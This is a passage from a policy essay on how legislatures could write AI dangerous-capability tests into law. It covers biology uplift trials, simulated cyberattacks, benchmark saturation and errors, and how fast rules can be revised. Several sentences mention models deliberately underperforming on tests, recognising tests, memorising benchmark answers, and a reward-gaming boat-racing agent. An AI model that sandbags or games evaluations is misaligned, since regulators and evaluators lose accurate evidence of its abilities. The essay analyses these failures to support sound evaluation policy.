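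| Uplift to harm | More people can produce and release a listed virus | The model helps at a step where people now fail, and nothing stops them at a later one |

How much danger a given uplift implies depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. A state programme starts with money, staff and laboratories, while a novice starts with almost nothing, and a model adds a few rungs to either ladder. It may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it can't supply the centrifuges. The same 64% can therefore mean very different levels of danger, and a cut-off chosen with amateurs in mind may be wrong for trained biologists.

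*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming models reached several listed capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The extra 1.2 percentage points come to 1,200 expected deaths a year. But these figures are opinions, and because the question combined several capabilities, a drafter can't work out from the answers how much risk goes with a given score on one test.

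### What success and failure prove

A test score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If a model solves a task without cheating, it can do that task, even if the test is poorly designed. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers didn't elicit its full ability, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately did worse.

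When the question is danger rather than ability, failing a test seems to be more informative than passing it. Luca Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, observes that a model that fails a test much easier than making a weapon is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can't answer factual questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through growing one, but plenty of harmless models can answer them.

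Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failing a test is good evidence of safety only if a model must be able to do the test task in order to do the dangerous one. If there is another route to the same harm, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. Passing is strong evidence of danger only if being able to do the test task is nearly sufficient for causing the harm. Drafters can make a test so easy that any dangerous model would pass it, or so hard that hardly any harmless model would, but few tests meet both conditions.

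In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten are dangerous. As before, missing a dangerous model costs $200 million, and wrongly restricting a harmless one costs $10 million.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless models caught, of 90 | 50 | 1 |
| Chance that a caught model is dangerous | 17% | 80% |
| Chance that a model not caught is dangerous | 0% | 6% |
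| Total cost of errors | $500 million | $1,210 million |

At these costs, the easy test is the better trigger, even though five out of six models it flags are harmless. A legislature might accept that error rate if the consequence is a review of safeguards. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend on the same evidence, because the developer could show that most models with such scores are harmless.

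### Which assumptions anyone can check

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers state the assumptions behind their tests. They list three for existing models: that evaluators have considered every route to harm, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that testers have brought out the model's full ability. They think a developer might be able to justify all three when assessing the risk of people misusing a model. For the risk of a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify the last two, and they expect the first to be much harder to justify because a model may notice routes that people don't.

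A reviewer can show that a list of routes to harm is incomplete by finding a missing one, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Elicitation is easier for outsiders to check, because testers can run a positive control. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers should have more freedom than attackers, such as access to a model without safety training and permission to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. Testers lose most of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then retrain it.

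Researchers can directly check how well test tasks match dangerous tasks by having people use the model while they work in a laboratory and seeing whether they do as well as the score would suggest.

A law that acts before training needs seven more assumptions, because it has to predict what the next model will do from tests on the current one. Developers usually do this by testing for "precursor" capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Evaluators must then have:

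- foreseen the next model's routes to harm
- chosen precursors that really do have to come first
- found tasks that measure them
- elicited them fully
- left enough of a gap in computing power to stop in time
- tracked everything that makes models better
- turned all of this into accurate forecasts

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to do the tracking if they report honestly. They find that the assumptions about the order in which capabilities appear, and the gap between them, currently lack rigorous justification, and that the forecasts have no track record. The virus duty avoids most of these problems because it begins at release.

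Under their strict remedy, developers would publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts would review them, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate. But they say many of these assumptions can't be well justified today, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would stop a good deal of frontier development at once. "Inadequate" is also an open standard, so the hardest question about a fixed test would still depend on somebody's judgement.

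### A test hard enough to justify costly action

Righetti imagines a chief executive who must decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The model does well on biology questions, but critics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts therefore write questions that a search engine can't answer, and AISI found that models did as well on such a test as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look things up. Critics then say that laboratory work takes more than knowledge. When tested on finding faults in laboratory procedures, models did much worse than researchers with doctorates, so in 2024 the chief executive could still feel reassured.

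Righetti worries about what happens when models pass that test too. Each time, someone can reasonably object that the test was easier than the real task, and developers respond with a slightly harder one. Models might eventually match experts on every existing test while the people in charge still think the evidence is too weak to justify locking down a model or pausing work. Righetti therefore proposes agreeing in advance on a result that would justify expensive measures.

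The proposed test is a large randomised trial in which people with no expertise try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half have AI mentors and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage. Over about three months, they find and adapt a procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills. Anyone who succeeds gets a large reward. With 150 participants, the grants would cost $7.5 million, not counting the laboratory, staff or rewards.

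A legislature would still have to decide what success rate counts as dangerous. Righetti asks whether it would be frightening enough if 5% of participants succeeded, or whether the figure should be 50%. A harmless virus may also be easier to make than a dangerous one, and an attacker faces other obstacles outside the laboratory.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Righetti was later a senior author on a trial that comes closer to this design than a written test can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, 77 of them had language models and the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous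 requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff taught them safety but no technique.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that stand in for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

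The partial results look somewhat better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

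So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a better chance:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ is the rate with them. Doubling the odds from 6.6% gives a p₂ of about 12.4%. For a 90% chance of detection in a one-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282, so n is about 435 per group. At Righetti's figure of $50,000 each, the 870 participants would receive about $43 million in grants, and the result would cover only one generation of models. A regulator could pay for that once to find out what a cheaper test's scores mean, but could hardly do so before every release.

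The trial also doesn't show how much later models help novices. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before it ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. They expect people to get better at using models, and think specialised biology models and easier interfaces could help further. They also left out some real difficulties, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. A regulator who cited 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that a model released in late 2026 is safe would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

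### The same generation of models on paper

On written and computer-based tests, models of the same period helped novices a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with or without access to models, including several from Hong's trial. With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

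On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments, the contrast with the laboratory is starker.

| | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2% on the same virology test, lower than the assisted novices. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, though each did many, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

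Even outside the laboratory, novices did not make full use of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. Novices may not know which follow-up question to ask or which answer to trust. In Hong's trial, models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because cell culture is easier to learn by watching.

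In one of Zhang's tests, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for a virology design problem, and novices with models no longer did better than those without. They scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for novices without models. The instructions contained mistakes and the models sometimes refused to help, which weakens this result, but it may mean that part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source.

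Written tests also give conflicting results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares several models, including o3, which Hong's participants could use. All of them beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but fell below the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about faults in published laboratory procedures. Both tests measure laboratory troubleshooting, yet a statute with a cut-off at "expert level" would have covered o3 under the first and exempted it under the second.

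A test closer to the real work might have been a better guide, though still a limited one. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, but they didn't carry the procedures out. If Protocol P consisted of tasks like that, its score would measure planning ability, and the regulator would still have to guess how many people who could write a procedure could also carry it out.

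### A simulated network with no defenders

In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself, so its user's skill matters less. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the attacker must steal passwords and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected database.

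In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because with so few attempts, the newer one would lead by at least that much almost one time in five even if they were equally good.

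A drafter who wanted a 60% cut-off would have to choose whether to apply it to steps or to whole attacks. The April checkpoint completed 69% of the steps but only 30% of the attacks. Even 30% may understate the danger, because an attacker who can try five times at that rate has an 83% chance of at least one success. But that calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in the simulation. This is often not the case in a real company, where the first failure may alert the security staff.

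AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks are small and vulnerable, that the model starts with access to them, and that they have no active defenders or defensive software. The tests also don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. From the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

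Failing one of these tests also doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the skill being tested. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. A month later, the newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

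Researchers have also run a trial of whether AI helps people hack, but its result became outdated within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports on 157 participants who tried to break into computer systems between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to most results, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI.

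RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, models that can run commands and act on the results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus, solved each challenge in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, and the instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but a regulator who had relied on the human trial would have been wrong whichever contributed more.

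Biology may not follow the same course, because a program can't yet do a novice's lab work. Still, the RAND results are a good reason not to treat Hong's trial as lasting reassurance.

### False negatives and false positives

Each inference in the chain can fail in either direction.

| Inference | How a dangerous model escapes | How a harmless model gets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Score to capability | Testers elicit too little, or the model holds back | The model has seen the answers or cheats |
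| Capability to uplift | Users add tools, training or other models that the testers left out | Novices can't use the answers, or could have found them elsewhere |
| Uplift to harm | The test covers the wrong route, or the attacker already has a laboratory | Attackers still lack materials, or defenders stop them |

Some of the errors in the right-hand column are temporary. A novice who couldn't use a model's answers in 2025 may be able to use them once someone builds a better interface. The false positive would then become a correct warning, even though the model's score hadn't changed.

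A law that tests one product at a time can easily miss dangerous abilities that come from added tools, further training or other models. The RAND challenges show what tools can do. As an example of further training, CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took experts, laboratory screening and commercial DNA, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do. But it shows that people with those resources can give a model an ability that a test of the original model might not reveal.

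Combinations of models are an even harder case for a named test. Suppose two models each solve 50 of Protocol P's 100 tasks, and 30 of those tasks are the same. Together they solve 70, so a person with access to both could get more help than the 60% cut-off allows, even though neither developer falls under the duty. But the user would have to know which answer to believe, and about half of Zhang's assisted participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Agents may need less human judgement to combine their work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model continue an attack that a different model had begun, which saved time and money.

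A drafter could have testers run Protocol P with other public models available as tools. But then a weak model might be classed as dangerous because a strong one did the work, and its developer could fairly complain. The test would have to measure how much more the models achieve with the new one than without it, and it would need updating whenever another company released a model.

Test scores can also hide differences among models that clearly pass. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing working attacks, but the gap barely showed on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, because scores were already near the maximum. A law that used such benchmarks to set stricter duties for more dangerous models could put both in the same class.

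### Against unaided judgement

A defender of fixed tests can accept all this and reply that officials would do worse without a test. There is some evidence on how well experts predict such results. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the outcome of Hong's trial. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Both figures were too high, and the large effect the forecasters expected didn't appear.

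Experts made the opposite mistake about written tests by underestimating how well models would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect a model to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 could already do it. A regulator that can run the test should do so rather than rely on experts' impressions of what a model can do.

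The expert forecasters predicted uplift in a laboratory better than test scores did. They expected models to multiply success by 2.25, which is only just inside the interval of 0.69 to 2.35 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the core tasks. Carrying over the scores from the Virology Capabilities Test would have given a factor of more than five, well outside that interval. The forecasters were wrong, but they correctly suspected that laboratory work is harder than answering questions. This is one trial, and it would be unwise to draw a general rule from it.

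My reading of these results would favour tests for measuring capability and trials or expert judgement for the rest of the chain.

Barnett and Thiergart take the compatible view that developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the underlying assumptions, but shouldn't use the results to argue that a model is safe. The protocol clause allows that argument whenever a model scores below 60%.

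## How a test written into law goes out of date

A cut-off of 60% on Protocol P reflects the models, users and defences of the year the legislature chose it. The annex can fix the 100 tasks, but the models, users and defences will keep changing. Models may improve until they all score close to 100%. Researchers may discover that the marking scheme contains wrong answers. Better laboratory tools may make a model scoring 50% as dangerous as one scoring 60% used to be. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming, which have longer records than tests of dangerous capabilities, show how fast a test can go out of date.

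### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it was released in July 2025, 48 of them private. The best early score by a model was 6.3%, or three of 48 problems, according to AI World, and about 5% according to other accounts.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition, which works out to 40 of its 41 private problems. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), says that Astra then solved the last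 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had wanted early warning of unusually strong reasoning and imposed a duty on any model scoring at least 50% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro would have stayed well below the line. Astra would have scored almost twice the required figure, and a far more capable successor could have added only 2.4 points. The clause would still have covered the strongest models, but nobody could have used it to single out the most capable of them for heavier duties. (METR's time-horizon suite, which is unreliable above 16 hours, has the same limitation.)

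Epoch soon had a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Astra scored 3% on them with a budget of $300 per problem. No formula converts 50% on Tier 4 into a score on the new test, so a legislature that switched tests would have to decide again how much ability counts as dangerous.

Tier 4 also contained many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. A statute that named the 2025 edition would have kept all 19 faulty problems. If every fault had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a model that answered every problem correctly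 would have scored 62%, and no model could have reached a legal cut-off of 70%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five earlier, smaller version changes between November 2025 and January 2026. In the first, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they increasingly ran out. In the last, it found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems and adjusted several models' scores. On a test of 48 problems, solving 15 gives a score of 31% and solving 14 gives 29%. If a law had set its cut-off at 30%, one regraded answer could have decided whether it covered GPT-5.2 Pro.

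### Two coding tests in five months

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated tests check the repair. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. OpenAI selected its 500 problems from 1,699 that had each been reviewed by three engineers.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that this review had missed many faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automated tests required details that were not in the description, such as a particular name for a new function. A model that failed only those 82 problems would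 score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Models that had memorized the answers could overcome some of these faults. The problems came from public code, and all three models that OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, it recalled release notes that named a setting the hidden tests required. A law with a cut-off of 85% would therefore have tended to cover models that had been trained on the answers, whether or not they were the best at programming.

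OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Top scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI now estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of Pro's tests were too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

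An agency that had to replace Verified in February 2026 would have had good reason to choose Pro. OpenAI recommended it, and the Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard. If writing the new rule took a year, the rule would have taken effect about seven months after OpenAI disowned Pro. Public comments might have prevented this by citing *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which was apparently written the day after OpenAI's recommendation and describes a full audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

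These audits are also awkward for the agency because OpenAI makes models that the tests measure. A developer is well placed to find faults in a benchmark, but under the virus duty it would look hardest for the faults that raise its own score.

### A number that no longer tracks ability

A measure can have no mistakes and no upper limit and still stop tracking danger. Training compute is the clearest example. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators adopted compute thresholds while developers were getting predictable gains from larger training runs. Developers then found that models also improve when they use more computation to reason about each question. A count of training operations largely misses these gains. Caputo concedes that law needs some specificity, but warns that too much can become a trap when the technology changes.

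Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes how a threshold of 10^26 operations may soon cover many ordinary models and miss some unusually capable ones. No model on the market had passed that threshold when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute.

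### Supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

The American supercomputer controls, which set a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), show both errors over a longer period. They were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the successive limits.

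| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose by a factor of 436 in nine years, doubling about once a year. Whenever foreign manufacturers' machines exceeded the old limit, American companies lost sales abroad because customers could buy equally fast machines elsewhere.

In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. After that, no limit in MTOPS could work, because a buyer could build a cluster from machines that were each below the limit. The government kept raising the limit anyway and didn't replace MTOPS until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which the limit had no significant relation to its purpose.

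A regulator allowed only to adjust a number can't fix this kind of failure. Protocol P has a similar weakness, since two models that each score 50% may solve 70 tasks between them. Lowering the cut-off for individual models would catch more of these pairs, but also many models that are harmless on their own or in any combination.

### The Delaney Clause

Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law in 1958, and it became stricter over the following decades although its wording stayed the same. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that induces cancer in people or animals, with no minimum dose. In 1958, chemists usually measured traces in parts per million. They later learned to detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion, and toxicologists tested many more chemicals on animals. Scientists therefore found carcinogens in foods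 that had seemed free of them, though the foods were no more dangerous than before.

In 1977 the FDA proposed a ban on saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener in the United States, because rats on very high doses had developed bladder tumours. The public objected, and Congress suspended the ban later that year. Congress renewed the suspension repeatedly but did not amend the Delaney Clause.

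The FDA then tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved a dye, Orange No. 17, that it estimated had a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court overturned the approval in *Public Citizen v. Young*. The judges accepted that the risk was trivial, but held that the clause's version for colourings allowed no exceptions. In 1992 another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food. Congress took four more years to remove those residues from the clause and replace the flat ban with an open standard, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

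The clause still governs other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission to use the dye Red No. 3 in food because it had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency explained that the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't occur in humans.

Better elicitation could affect an AI law the way better chemistry affected this one. If Protocol P counted the best score that any tester could obtain, a model that had been on sale for two years might cross 60% because somebody wrote a better harness for it. The comparison with food is limited because attackers may now also be able to use an ability that testers discover in an old model, whereas a part per trillion of a dye remains harmless after a chemist detects it. Specifying the harness in the annex would spare the developer a surprise, but the test would miss that ability.

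### Misspecified rules

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains these failures with an idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points rather than for winning. It learned to circle and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. Points were a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the real goal. The article calls a legal rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

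The supercomputer limit was a reasonable proxy at first but became a poor one as computers improved. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, defined an autonomous vehicle too broadly from the start. It accidentally included many new cars that could brake by themselves to avoid a collision, and the legislature had to replace the definition.

The article accepts that some proxies are useful. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The article advises legislators to avoid proxies where they can, state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the rule still serves that purpose, and let agencies make changes quickly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence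 on how well purpose clauses work.

A statement of purpose would help a court interpret the phrase "such help" in the knowledge clause. It would do little for the protocol clause, because a judge cannot interpret 60% to mean 50%. In the Orange No. 17 case, the judges saw that a ban would hardly protect anyone, but they still applied the text.

### How long a revision takes

The table compares the ways to change a trigger. The durations for American agencies come from *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and the European total is an estimate.

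| Route | Realistic time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | A year or more, often several | Legislators may not act until a crisis |
| Agency rule with public comment | Several months to several years; White House review of major rules typically adds several months | The test may age faster than the procedure |
| Emergency waiver | Days to weeks once the text is ready | A court may decide there was no emergency |
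| European delegated act | Six months to a year | Parliament or the Council may object |
| New edition of an outside document | Immediate for the publisher; a further agency rule before it binds anyone in the United States | The law may point to an obsolete edition |

SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after launch. The corrected edition of Tier 4 lasted three months, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months. A new statute would have been too slow in every case. Ordinary rulemaking might have kept up with the first two tests if the agency had worked quickly, but not with their replacements. At the earlier rate of five models a year, a test with Tier 4's lifespan would be used for about six regulatory decisions.

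Ordinary rulemaking is slow. An American agency must usually publish its proposal, wait for comments, respond to them, publish a final rule and then allow at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. It may skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, after Nvidia had modified its chips to fall just outside the department's year-old restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a new rule covering the modified chips took effect less than a week after the department announced it. An agency would find it harder to claim an emergency each time models reached the top of a benchmark, because that is now predictable.

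In the European Union, the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds and supplement its benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary laws. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission must also draft the act and consult experts beforehand, which takes additional time.

When a US federal rule incorporates an outside publication by reference, it normally adopts one approved edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency amends the rule. An agency that adopted "Protocol P, as published by" a research institute therefore couldn't normally leave the institute to correct the test. An agency that had adopted Tier 4 in July 2025 would have missed the larger token budget and every correction.

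Congress could try to keep a named test current by writing "as revised from time to time" into the statute. A private publisher could then change the reach of a federal law, which invites a constitutional challenge. The publisher might also be funded by a developer that the law regulates. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so if the statute named FrontierMath, OpenAI would have funded the test that determined its own legal duties.

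### Redefining a term without Chevron

An agency with a fast procedure still needs the legal power to change a definition. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended Chevron deference, matters most to an agency that wants to revise a definition repeatedly. Under Chevron, the agency could replace one reasonable reading of an ambiguous word with another. Now it has to persuade the court, which is harder if it changes its definition every year, because courts find an agency more persuasive when its reading has stayed consistent over time.

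Suppose the regulator has defined "such help" in the knowledge clause as a score of 60% on Protocol P, and two years later changes this to 45% on a harder test. A developer can argue that because the statute's words haven't changed, their meaning can't have changed either. Congress should therefore expressly authorise the regulator to update the definition, as well as to set the first one.

Even an express power to update the test can be too narrow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a test of capabilities after somebody invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute. A court might strike down the addition under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an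 agency decides matters of great economic or political significance. If Congress then grants the agency a very broad power, unelected officials will decide which models to regulate, and the grant may violate constitutional limits on delegation.

For the virus duty, Congress could expressly allow the regulator to replace the tasks, the cut-off and the type of test, as long as the new test still identifies models that help untrained people produce listed viruses. The Delaney cases suggest that such a power was necessary even before the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024. Chevron applied only to ambiguous text, so it never let an agency replace a precise statutory test by interpretation. The FDA lost over Orange No. 17 because the text was clear.

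### Whether revision destroys certainty

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities in consultation with industry. The center would also develop a process for updating the definition regularly. The proposal doesn't specify the tests or the timetable. A definition based on capabilities would deal with the problem of outdated compute figures, but it would need tests, and the histories of Tier 4 and SWE-bench suggest that those tests would need replacing more often than once every few years.

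A developer could fairly object that a legislature names a test to give companies legal certainty, and that they lose this certainty if the regulator can easily change the test. To address this, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) suggests reviews at predictable intervals, set procedures and timelines, a competent body to make the changes, and a purpose clause that limits how far any change can go. For example, the clause could require that an updated test cover only models that are among the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk.

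Under these measures, a developer can't know what the cut-off will be in three years, but a frozen test doesn't reliably provide that certainty either. Saccharin producers faced a ban and then a suspension of the ban in the same year, and computer exporters saw their limit change three times in 2000. A developer mostly needs to know which test applies to the model it is about to release. The law can settle this by applying the version in force when the developer registers the model for testing, and by requiring several months' notice before a new version takes effect. The drawback is that a dangerous model may escape the law under the old version before the new one applies.

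A regulator can also make some changes to a test without changing which models count as dangerous. Before it corrects faulty tasks, it can run several reference models on both versions of the test. Suppose models that scored 52%, 60% and 68% on version 1 score 58%, 66% and 74% on version 2 (invented figures). Moving the cut-off from 60% to 66% keeps each of these models on the same side of it. That correction could safely go through a fast procedure. If the regulator instead wanted a stricter cut-off because laboratory tools had improved, it would be making a new decision about how much risk the public should bear, and it should have to consult the public first.

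This method needs reference models whose scores are spread around the cut-off. Once every current model scores 98% on version 1, the regulator can no longer use their scores to work out where the old cut-off would fall on a harder test. An annual review would let the regulator start on the replacement while models still scored 40% or 50%. With Tier 4, the regulator would have had to start early, because the best score reported above rose from 38% to 97.6% from one model on the list to the next.

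## Gaming a known test, and keeping the test secret

A regulator can keep Protocol P up to date and still get misleading scores, because developers also read the annex. If a score of 60% can delay a launch, any developer whose model is near that threshold has a reason to want a score just below it.

### Goodhart's law

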